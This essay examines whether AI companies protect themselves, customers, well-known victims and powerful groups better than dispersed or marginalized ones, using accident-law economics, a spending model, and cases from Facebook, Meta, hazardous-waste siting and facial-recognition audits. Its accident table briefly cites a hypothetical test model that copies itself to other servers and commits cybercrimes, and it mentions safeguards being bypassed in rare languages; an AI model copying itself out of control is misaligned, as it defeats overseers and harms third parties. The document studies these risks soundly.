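# Whose harms shape AI companies' safety priorities, and how the bias could be measured

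## Who can be harmed by an AI company, and where its priorities show

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose models that write text and code, make images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These models can hurt people in many ways, and no company has the staff or computing power to work on every harm at once. So each company chooses which harms to study, which to test for before a release and which to fix afterwards.

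Some harms cost the AI company money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a firm that uses another company's AI coding agent, a model that writes software on its own. The agent introduces a bug into a core technology platform, and systems shut down. The customer can cancel, demand compensation or sue, and other buyers will hear about it. But if a man uses an image model to make a fake nude picture of a colleague who has never used the product, she suffers the distress and the social harm, and the model's maker pays nothing unless a court, a regulator or a newspaper steps in. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses non-consensual intimate images as its example of a market failure. Economists call such a harm an externality, meaning that it falls on others and whoever causes it does not pay for it.

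Here, priority bias means that a company gives some groups of victims less protection than others for the same amount of harm. A company that works harder on the outage than on the pictures is not necessarily biased, because the outage may do more damage. If the outage is ten times as bad, spending ten times as much on it is reasonable.

### Five groups of victims

The company itself can be harmed by losing money, secrets or its reputation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI arrested.

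The next group is customers, meaning everyone who uses the product under the company's terms, whether or not they pay. Anyone else an AI system harms is a third party, and third parties vary widely in how easily they can get the company's attention.

A salient victim is identifiable, publicized and easy to connect with a product. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices, describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against firms including OpenAI and Google. The suits allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. The users who died were customers in the sense used here, but their families are salient third parties. Salient victims also attract allies. According to Hashim and Irwin, eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, and few children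 could have brought such a case alone.

Publicity alone does not make a victim salient in this sense. The same index mentions a military strike on a school in Minab that reportedly killed around 120 children. Press reports linked the strike to Anthropic's model. When asked about the company's possible role, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used. The children's deaths were widely reported, but their connection to a product remained unclear.

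Dispersed harm falls on many people, each of whom loses too little to act alone or can't trace the loss to its source. If a million people each lose $20 to AI-written scams, the total is $20 million, but no one loses enough to hire a lawyer. Large individual losses can also go untraced. A job applicant whom a screening model ranks low may never learn that a model was involved. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The harm from the fake pictures is salient when a newspaper reports on one named woman, and dispersed when pictures of thousands of women circulate in private chats.

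Marginalized groups have less money, legal protection or political influence than others, so they are less able to make a company respond. This category is based on social standing rather than relation to the company, so it overlaps with the customers and with both kinds of third party. A customer can get a worse product for the same price. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a Slovenian reasoning test in which several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect. Safeguards can weaken too. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get around them by writing in a language that is rare in the training data. As an example of harm to third parties, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Those patients had not chosen the algorithm, and most had no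 way to see how it affected them.

In one study, experts judged that the people most vulnerable to harm from AI are not those best placed to prevent it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts, who could revise their ratings after reading one another's answers and reasons. They rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor for 24 risks, using a five-point scale. "Affected stakeholders", meaning members of the public, consumers and employees subject to AI decisions, typically scored 4 to 5 for vulnerability but only 2 to 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 to 5 for responsibility and 3 to 4 for vulnerability, mostly because of lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulators.

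This is common in other industries, as Saeri and colleagues note. Airline passengers, for example, do not maintain the engines. The experts rated who is exposed and who should act, but not how much protection each group gets, so their ratings do not establish a priority bias. The category of affected stakeholders also groups together famous and unknown victims, and rich and poor ones.

### Three claims that people run together

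Complaints about AI companies' priorities tend to mix three claims:

1. Companies favour themselves over everyone else.
2. Companies favour salient victims over dispersed ones.
3. Companies favour powerful groups over marginalized ones.

A company could have any one of these biases without the others. Suppose a company spends 50 cents on preventing each dollar of harm to itself and 10 cents on each dollar of harm to anybody else, famous or obscure, rich or poor. It favours itself and shows no other bias. A second company might favour victims in the news, even over itself, by spending 50 cents per dollar of harm to them and 10 cents per dollar on its own losses and on victims nobody has heard of. A third might weigh its own losses no more heavily than other people's and ignore the press, but test its safeguards only in the languages of rich countries.

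The claims are hard to tell apart because one event often fits more than one of them. When a company changes its chatbot after a family sues, it may be responding to a salient victim or protecting its finances. To separate these explanations, one would need to see whether a company acts in a well-publicised case that poses no serious legal or commercial risk to it. Marginalization and salience are also hard to separate, since people with little money or influence find it harder to get a reporter or a lawyer interested. A fair test of the third claim has to compare marginalized and powerful victims whose cases are about equally well known.

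A company's legal form does not settle the first claim either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of "those materially affected by our conduct", and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty therefore covers third parties, but the directors decide how much weight to give them against the stockholders.

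### Product accidents and non-product accidents

Economists who study accidents have long distinguished customers from third parties. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, calls accidents that harm customers "product accidents" and those that harm third parties "non-product accidents." A power tool without a guard that injures its buyer causes a product accident, while an oil spill is a non-product accident because it injures people who may never have bought anything from the driller. Trout then divides each kind by the severity and frequency of the harm, and gives examples from frontier AI (the most capable models of the day).

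| | Product accident: the victim is a customer | Non-product accident: the victim is a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer takes faulty advice from a model and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Large (over $100 million), infrequent and acute | A customer's AI coding agent introduces a bug into a core platform, causing widespread shutdowns and delays | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

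Trout leaves out accidents that are both small and rare because they matter least, and leaves out frequent disasters partly because the AI industry has not yet had them.

The columns matter because customers can pressure a seller in a way that bystanders can't. A buyer who expects a product to cause harm will pay less for it or go to a competitor, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer. This pressure is weaker when buyers cannot see how safe the product is, and bystanders have no purchase to cancel. Trout concludes that legal liability is needed more for non-product accidents, of which pollution is the standard example.

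Real events do not always fit one category. Trout classifies the coding-agent outage as a product accident, but a widespread shutdown would also delay people who had never dealt with the agent's maker. The maker would face a claim for their losses only if the firm that bought the agent had to compensate them and passed on the claim.

Deliberate misuse needs separate treatment because Trout's table covers only accidents. Someone who makes a fake nude picture or runs a scam intends the harm. The distinction between customer and bystander still applies, and it matters more here. Customers want products that cause them fewer accidents, but in these cases the customer wants the output that hurts the victim, so a company that listens only to its users could end up protecting the victim less.

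The table also doesn't account for the salience or power of those harmed. A national newspaper with lawyers and an unknown illustrator are in the same cell if a model copies their work.

### Where priorities show

Outsiders can look for a company's priorities in six places, listed roughly from most to least public: frontier safety frameworks, published research, tests reported at release, product fixes, staff and spending.

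A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anyone can read these frameworks to see which harms they cover, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published none. Checking whether a company follows its own rules is harder, because there are no standardised external audits.

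Research papers are also public, and there are enough of them to count. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by topic. A corpus like that includes university research, so a study of companies has to pick out the papers their staff wrote. Even then, it misses whatever the companies chose not to publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may keep companies from studying or publicising findings that could hurt a product's sales or bring in regulators. If so, the harms that are worst for business would be under-represented in published papers, the record that outsiders find easiest to use.

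Companies usually publish some test results when they release a model, but in this first-party reporting the developer decides what to include. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, researchers who examined thirty AI agents found that developers shared plenty about what the agents could do but withheld evidence about safety practices. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' disclosure out of 100, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. One of the major gaps was the effect of models after deployment, when harm to third parties would appear.

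Users notice when an AI company adds a parental control or a new refusal to its product, and OpenAI publishes regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted. But outsiders rarely see the complaints a company received and set aside. Without those, it is difficult to know whether a fix came quickly because the harm was serious or because the victim was well known.

AI companies' staffing and spending are mostly private. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's safety head, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and that the company was merging its safety and research work under a new vice president. A reorganisation like this is weak evidence of a company's priorities, since it could mean that safety work is being absorbed or spread more widely. For its index, the Future of Life Institute surveyed nine companies to fill gaps in the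 public record, including on safety teams. Five answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

AI companies have recently begun to release some figures on how they use their computing power. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how AI companies divide their computing power. Anthropic put safety work at about 6% of its research and development computing for the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show that OpenAI devotes more computing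 power to safety. A single total for safety also does not show which victims the computing power protects.

Any such count also depends on what a company labels "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include all work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, but find that researchers often reserve the word for catastrophes. A company that uses the narrow meaning might do a lot about discrimination or privacy under another heading, and a study that searched only for "safety" would miss that work. A study could also make the opposite mistake and treat a stated concern as protection. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on loss of skills and addiction as neglected AI risks, finds that discrimination and hate speech have always been a primary consideration for companies building generative AI. It adds that its map shows what companies prioritise,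 whether or not they address the threat.

### Four views

People who study these choices disagree about whether they are biased, and toward whom. On the economic view, companies guard against the harms they expect to pay for and neglect the rest, so protection depends on the internalization rate, the share of a harm's full cost that the company expects to bear. Critics of the safety agenda, including Silva, argue that its founders and funders defined safety around hypothetical catastrophes and left out people whom AI already harms, particularly Black people. Those most concerned with catastrophe reply that the largest neglected group is everyone, because no company could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed millions or ended humanity. On the market view, customers, reputation and existing law already make companies take much of the care they should. *Market Incentives for AI Safety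 Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers a formal model of this position, with mixed results.

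## The economic view that companies guard against the harms they pay for

The economic view comes from the study of accident law. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) describes someone whose activity might injure a stranger and who can lower the risk by spending money on care. If x is the spending, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm an accident would do, then society's total cost is x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The best level of care minimizes that sum. Some accidents will still happen at that level, because further precautions would cost more than the harm they avert.

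Shavell gives the example of an accident that would cause a loss of 100. With no care, the chance of an accident is 15%, so the expected harm is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts the chance to 8%, for a total of 14, so moderate care is best for society. An injurer who never pays for accidents takes no care, because care would cost him at least 3 and save him nothing. If he has to pay for every accident, his expected costs are the same as society's, so he chooses moderate care out of self-interest.

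Most companies fall in between. In Shavell's example, moderate care costs 3 but saves only 2.5 for an injurer who expects to pay for half of any loss, so he does nothing. Care is worthwhile for him only if he expects to pay more than 60% of the loss.

Shavell also gives a numerical example of how customers can push firms to take care. Suppose a water heater costs 10 to make and causes 9 in expected damage to the buyer's home, but spending 2 on care would cut the damage to 3. A buyer who knows this will choose the careful firm's heater, which costs 15 including expected damage, over the careless firm's, which costs 19. If buyers can't tell one firm's heaters from another's, a firm gains nothing by taking care, and without liability neither firm does. Bystanders can't apply this pressure, so their protection depends more on liability.

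*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a later summary, describes how injurers escape paying for harm. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, as often happens with pollution, or the injurer may not have enough money to pay. Victims also don't sue when a lawsuit would cost more than they lost, even if the injurer could have prevented the loss for a hundredth of its amount. The million people who each lose $20 to an AI-written scam would each spend more than that on a lawsuit.

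Shavell also points out a gap in the negligence rule, which covers most accidents. Under this rule, an injurer pays only if a court finds that he took too little care. A court can judge whether a man should have leashed his dog, but it can't easily judge how often he should have walked it or how much research a firm should have done. A company that meets the usual standard of care may therefore have no legal reason to investigate a harm that nobody has studied yet.

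### The argument applied to AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while working at OpenAI. They argue that customers, lawsuits and regulators give AI companies the same reasons to be careful as other firms, but that each appears to be weaker in AI. Buyers can't inspect a complex model for safety, and regulators struggle to do so too.

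Many of the victims also have no dealings with the company. If a court uses a biased model to decide who waits for trial in jail, the bias hurts the accused, who did not buy the model. The workers who lose their jobs to automation may not be the people who profit from it. If AI makes everyone trust online sources less, the harm is spread so widely that it would be hard to hold any one company responsible. Future generations can't punish today's companies. Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in preventing each of these harms.

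They often assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe it. Other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, usually make a company more careful and rarely less, so the assumption gives something like a worst case. They also warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so. One of their examples is Microsoft, which asked for regulation of facial recognition. A company might prefer to sell a system that nobody can use to suppress political speech, but if misuse costs it nothing, the safeguards may not be worth their price.

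Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument about market failure and explain why it is uncertain who will pay. Existing tort, contract and criminal law already apply to AI companies. But a victim may have to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and much of the information about how the company manages risk is private. Responsibility is also divided among the model's developer, the firm that built an application on the model, the firm that deployed the application, and the user. If each expects the others to pay most of the cost, none has much reason to prevent the harm.

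### A model with two groups of victims

All these arguments are about the internalization rate, r. A small model shows how much depends on it. Let a company face a harm of size H, and suppose that spending x on prevention leaves H/(1+x) of it. The first unit of spending halves the harm, and each further unit does less. The company pays for its precautions and for its share of the harm that remains, so it chooses x to minimise

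x + rH/(1+x).

A little more spending saves the company money at the rate rH/(1+x)². It stops when that rate has fallen to 1, because after that each unit spent saves less than a unit. Setting rH/(1+x)² equal to 1 gives

x = √(rH) − 1.

If rH is 1 or less, the company spends nothing.

Suppose that two groups each face a harm of 100. The company expects to pay for 81% of the harm to the first group and 4% of the harm to the second, perhaps because the first group are customers with good lawyers. The last column shows what the company would do for a group whose harm it paid for in full.

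| | First group (r = 0.81) | Second group (r = 0.04) | Full payment (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on prevention | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Harm that remains | 11.1 | 50 | 10 |
| Harm averted per extra unit of spending | 1.23 | 25 | 1 |

The bottom row equals 1/r for each group. The company stops spending when its own saving per extra unit spent falls to 1. It saves only a share r of the harm averted, so the harm averted per unit is then 1/r. These rates apply to a small amount of extra spending. Because returns diminish, a whole extra unit would avert slightly less for the first group (1.1) and much less for the second (16.7). A different formula for the remaining harm would change the spending figures, but the bottom row would still be 1/r as long as returns diminish smoothly and the company spends something on each group.

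The company in this example has nothing against the second group and applies the same rule to both. Even so, it wastes much of its safety budget. It spends 9 units and leaves 61.1 units of harm, while dividing the same 9 units equally would leave 36.4. The harm to the second group would have to be about twenty times as large for that group to get the 8 units that the first group gets.

The rate can also exceed 1. A scandal over one well-known victim might cost a company more than the victim lost, so the company would spend more on preventing similar cases than the harm alone would justify.

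Competition widens the gap. Askell and colleagues argue that when companies race to release a product first, a company that cuts safety work to move faster gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Drug companies race too, but the paper suggests that safety holds up better there because regulation, liability and the market make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the model, a race raises the price of care because the company must now count the time each unit takes as well as the money. If the price quadruples, the company buys 3.5 units of care for the first group, down from 8, and none for the second. A race could therefore leave the people whose harm costs the company least without protection, while customers still have a fair amount.

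### Cars and pedestrians

Cars can injure both their buyers and strangers. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances or make a driver lose control. The fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars, but only the people in the cars could respond by switching to another carmaker. On the economic view, we would therefore expect carmakers to protect the people in their cars better than the people outside them.

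Some precautions, such as good brakes, protect both groups at once, whereas the model above assumed that the company could spend on each group separately. If one precaution covers both, the company adds together what it expects to pay for each. With the same two rates, it spends 8.2 units and leaves 10.8 units of harm to each group. The group with the 4% rate is then almost as safe as it would be if the company paid for everything. So the economic view predicts a large gap only where a company can protect its customers without protecting others, as with an airbag inside the car or a privacy setting that covers only account holders. A fix that stops a coding agent from writing insecure software, however, helps everyone whose data the software handles, including people who have never heard of the agent.

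Even if occupants get more protection than pedestrians, payment may not be the reason. A carmaker can protect an occupant with a steel frame and a seat belt, but it can do less for a pedestrian hit at speed. Giving pedestrians less protection could be reasonable if each unit of protection costs more for them than for occupants.

Comparing countries might help to separate the two explanations. Shavell notes that injurers in car-pedestrian accidents in the United States pay only if they were negligent, while in Germany and France they are strictly liable and pay regardless of fault. If people guard more against harms they pay for, pedestrians should be safer in Germany and France, all else being equal, but roads, speeds and vehicles also differ between the countries. The rules also apply to drivers and owners, so they affect a carmaker only if buyers start to prefer cars that do less damage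 to pedestrians.

### Hazardous waste and neighbourhoods

Research on hazardous waste offers a better test because it directly compares payment with other explanations. Hamilton (1995), in *Testing for environmental racism*, examined where commercial hazardous-waste firms in the United States planned to expand their capacity between 1987 and 1992. The population of the zip codes where they planned to expand was on average 25% non-white, compared with 18% in those without a net expansion.

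Hamilton tested three explanations for where firms choose to put plants. The first was discrimination by polluters or politicians. The second was that richer or better-educated residents will pay more for a clean environment. The third was that communities differ in how likely they are to organise against a plant, and firms avoid those that will, because opposition makes a site more expensive. The third explanation fitted the firms' choices best.

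This is close to what the model describes. The firm expects the same pollution to cost it more in some places than in others, and it goes where it expects to pay less. The result also shows how a racial gap can arise even if the firm has no racial motive. Race may still have mattered, because discrimination elsewhere may be why some communities find it harder to organise.

Boyce, Klemer and colleagues (1999) note that such findings change with the geographic unit a researcher uses. They add that poor and minority families may move in after a facility has lowered property values, so who lives near waste sites today does not show what the firms intended. Hamilton's study is less open to this second problem because it uses firms' expansion plans. When researchers use newer methods to measure who lives close to a site, racial disparities persist even after they control for economic and political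 conditions, so factors such as housing discrimination may also contribute. Unequal payment is a well-supported explanation of the firms' plans, but it probably does not fully explain who lives beside hazardous waste.

### Facebook's work against misinformation

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. According to Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years* (2021), which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting, employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content. About 2.8 million of those hours, or 87%, went to content posted in the United States.

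Accounts differ on the size of the split and what it measures. NZ Herald describes 87% and 13% as shares of a budget for developing algorithms that detect misinformation. Another internal summary, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021), gives 84% for the United States and 16% for everywhere else. All the accounts show a large gap, but they cover only misinformation, which was one part of Facebook's safety work.

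Facebook's users are customers in the sense used here, so the gap is within a single group of victims. It is also the reverse of how the users were distributed. The Logic (2021) reported that almost three-quarters of Facebook's daily users lived outside the United States, Canada and Europe. The United States and Canada together brought in nearly half of the company's revenue.

Revenue therefore explains at most part of the gap. If safety work had followed revenue, the United States would have received less than half of it. But revenue differs from the internalization rate, which depends on how much a harm in each country would hurt Facebook. Harm in the United States could bring congressional hearings, bad press and nervous advertisers. These consequences may well have been more concentrated in the United States than revenue was, though nobody has published a figure for them.

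Several other causes are possible. The United States held a presidential election in 2020, and Facebook stepped up its policing of misinformation and hate speech before the vote. If the danger was greater there that year, some of the extra work was justified.

A company that cared equally about everyone could also end up doing less for speakers of small languages. TIME reported that Facebook found automated moderation much harder in languages from outside North America and Europe, and in 2020 had no algorithm to screen for misinformation in Burmese. Platformer's *The tier list*, also based on Haugen's documents, cites an internal note that building hate speech classifiers (programs that flag a type of content) for a priority country typically takes a year. An English classifier works in many countries, while one for a smaller language may serve only a few million people.

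This can't explain India, where Hindi alone has hundreds of millions of speakers. Facebook put India in its top tier for election protection, alongside Brazil and the United States. Yet its own investigators wrote that without Hindi and Bengali classifiers, much of the anti-Muslim material they had studied was "never flagged or actioned". They also had not proposed sanctions against the nationalist organisation behind it, citing "political sensitivities". Protecting people can hurt a company when it angers a government, which the simple model leaves out. Digital Planet, a research programme at Tufts University, argued that Facebook's critics had neglected India too.

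Facebook's director of human rights policy, Miranda Sissons, told Platformer that the company followed United Nations guidance and set priorities by a harm's scale, its severity and whether the company could remedy it. None of these criteria depends on whether Facebook pays for the harm. But Facebook had no misinformation classifiers for Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, three countries it had placed in its highest risk category. A spokeswoman said native speakers were reviewing posts in more than 70 languages.

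Business Insider reports that Facebook spent three times as much time on "brand safety", which includes keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers might find objectionable. It is not clear which hours the comparison refers to, but on any reading, brand safety took more time than misinformation outside the United States did. This fits the economic view well, because advertisers pay Facebook directly and can leave. The economic view would also predict the gap overall, but the election and the cost of new languages could account for much of it.

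### Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

More recent documents from Meta, Facebook's parent company, show managers comparing what the company earned from a harm with what that harm might cost it. The Reuters reporters Horwitz and Tham found that Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam advertisements, but was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the ones that posed a "higher legal risk". Its staff concluded that this income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

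Fortune (2025) reports that Meta would also give up at most 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million, to act against suspicious advertisements. Meta estimated that checking every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion to set up and up to 4.8% of revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The documents state that Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent. A spokesman told Reuters that this is not the company's policy, according to AML Intelligence.

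Regulators in Taiwan required checks on financial advertisers and warned that fines could exceed Meta's local profits. According to Communicate Online's *Meta Devised ‘Playbook’ to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals*, Meta complied, and Taiwanese officials said that scam investment advertisements fell sharply. Meta already knew how to check an advertiser's identity, so neither language nor technical difficulty explains why it had waited. But it was following a direct legal order, so this is weaker evidence about how companies respond to cost alone.

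Meta's staff also found that when the company blocked scam advertisements in one country, its systems often redirected them to other countries. The simple model doesn't include this effect because it treats the harm to each group as fixed. If a safeguard moves harm from one group to another, making a company pay for the first group's losses can leave the second group worse off.

In one internal analysis, Meta estimated that rules making it liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion, according to Carrier Management (2025). Based on Meta's own figures and its annual revenue of $164.5 billion, checking every advertiser in the world could cost up to about $9.9 billion in the first year. Liability in Europe and Britain alone could therefore have nearly justified checking advertisers worldwide.

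### When unequal payment becomes bias against a group

The economic argument predicts that companies will neglect harms they don't pay for, whoever suffers them. For example, an AI company that expects to bear 4% of the cost of any harm its image model does to a stranger will protect a surgeon in Boston and a street trader in Lagos equally badly. That would be a bias in favour of the company and its customers, but not a racial or regional one.

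The economic view implies a bias against marginalized groups only if the internalization rate is lower for those groups. Hamilton's waste firms and Meta's response to Taiwan both suggest that it can be. The rate depends on whether people can organise and find a lawyer, how much a court would award them and whether their government can threaten a large company. All of these vary with wealth and political power. The economic view can therefore explain a bias against poor countries or racial minorities, but anyone who uses it that way has to show that the rates differ, not just that the victims are marginalized and the company did little for them.

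The premise also makes the explanation testable. If unequal payment causes a gap in protection between two groups, the gap should close when the company expects to pay the same for both. If it doesn't close, and protecting each group costs the same, something else is contributing to it.

Goodwill might be part of that. Suppose the company in the two-group example cares a fifth as much about harm it doesn't pay for as about harm it does. The harm left to the second group then falls from 50 to about 21, while the first group's hardly changes. Even a little general concern for strangers would therefore help the people whom the law protects least a lot. But concern is often selective, and if a company's staff worry mainly about people like themselves, they will protect some strangers better than others even when harm to any stranger costs the company the same.

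Economists who hold this view usually object more to waste than to unfairness. In the example, they would want the company to spend more on the second group because that money prevents more harm, whether the group is rich or poor. Shavell leaves the distribution of harm out of the analysis, arguing that a government can compensate the losers through taxes and transfers, but acknowledges that one might not assume it will. That assumption is especially doubtful when an American company harms people in Ethiopia or Myanmar, because no tax system connects the company to the people it harms.

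## The critics' view that safety was defined without the people already harmed

The company in the two-group example knew how much harm each group suffered and only had to decide how much of it to prevent. Critics of the safety agenda ask how a company decides what counts as a harm in the first place, and who takes part in that decision.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made this complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI. The big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Lazar and Nelson argued that the technical research agenda was inadequate and that AI safety needed a sociotechnical approach, which studies a model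 together with the people, institutions and incentives around it.

### Two harms that outsiders measured

Critics often begin with two studies of products already on the market. The products have changed since, but the studies show how a company's own tests can miss a serious fault.

Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, found that face-detection software didn't register her face until she put on a white mask. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) later tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was at most 0.8%. For darker-skinned women, it was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. The usual test sets would have hidden much of this gap, because lighter-skinned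 people made up about 80% of one and 86% of another.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

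The second study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), examined the health algorithm that under-referred Black patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost and treated that as a measure of how ill the patient was. But Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they received less treatment. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Enrolling people by illness instead would have raised the Black share of enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer confirmed the result on its own data for 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%.

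No court ordered either company response. Critics conclude that the companies had lacked a measurement, and that they lacked it because nobody like Buolamwini had helped design the tests. An economist could answer that naming three companies in public made a bad score expensive, which would explain why Amazon and Kairos lagged. That answer fits the health algorithm less well, since the study didn't name the product and its maker cooperated before publication. Still, hospitals and insurers had wanted a forecast of costs, and this demand helps explain why the software measured the wrong thing.

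### How a definition directs the work

To explain why such gaps persist, critics trace a definition from the people who wrote it to the research that gets published.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how people interested in effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible), longtermism (giving great moral weight to the distant future) and threats to human survival merged into a single small community with its own values and methods. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions connect its members, who work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. According to Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, one of its forums serves as a substitute for a journal because it limits contributions to people whom the moderators judge to be experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini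 point out that the boundaries of a field also affect whom politicians treat as an expert.

The community's definition of safety then shapes what companies test for. According to Silva and Oduro, frontier safety frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Most set no threshold at which a company must act if its model disadvantages Black people in housing, employment or criminal justice, so they give company staff no reason to test for it. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere includes discriminatory outcomes among the harms it covers. Companies wrote these rules internally, without consulting the communities their models affect.

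Silva and Oduro next argue that tests shape which work researchers can fund and publish, because tests settle what counts as progress. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who suspect that a few industrialists' money and ideology limit what mainstream computer science can publish. The link from tests to research is the weakest part of the argument. If frameworks steered publication, journals and conferences should carry many papers on bioweapons and dangerous capabilities, but Silva and Oduro count very few.

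Finally, researchers file harms that fall outside the definition of safety under "bias" or "ethics", even when safety work causes them. Several teams found that filters meant to remove toxic language hurt speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro note that the teams framed and published this finding as ethics, although a safety measure had failed the people it was supposed to protect.

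Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics also mostly work apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. But about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both fields.

### Wynter, Gebru and Torres on why some people are missing

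So far the argument would apply to any group with no say in how safety is defined, but Silva and Oduro think there is a reason why Black people in particular have none. They take it from Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican novelist and theorist, who argued in 2003 that modern Western thought treats the white, propertied, rational man as though he represented all human beings. Wynter called this the "overrepresentation" of Man. It gave colonisers and slaveholders a justification, because they could regard anyone who differed from this model as less than human.

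Silva and Oduro read the definition of AI safety the same way. They argue that when the field chooses which dangers threaten "humanity", it also chooses whose well-being stands for everyone's. It then treats harm to those people as a catastrophe and harm to others as a bias. They consider racism against Black people to have been catastrophic by any reasonable standard, because it shaped slavery, colonial rule and the worldwide distribution of land and labour. They also criticise AI ethics, because it too grew out of Western philosophy.

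They also said in advance what would count against their reading, such as more research on race appearing at the mainstream conferences where safety researchers publish. Their paper counts came out as they expected. But anyone who thinks safety and ethics researchers simply do different jobs would have expected much the same counts, so the results do little to confirm Wynter's theory in particular.

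Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2024) blame a set of ideologies that they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four expect technology to remake or surpass human beings, and rationalism is a movement for clearer thinking that grew up around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises their argument that all seven are closely tied to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. It also reports their claim that sympathetic billionaires have funded these ideas with tens of billions of dollars, which helped to start the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to perform any intellectual task. On a page also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute,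 DAIR, the two argue that racism, classism and other eugenic attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

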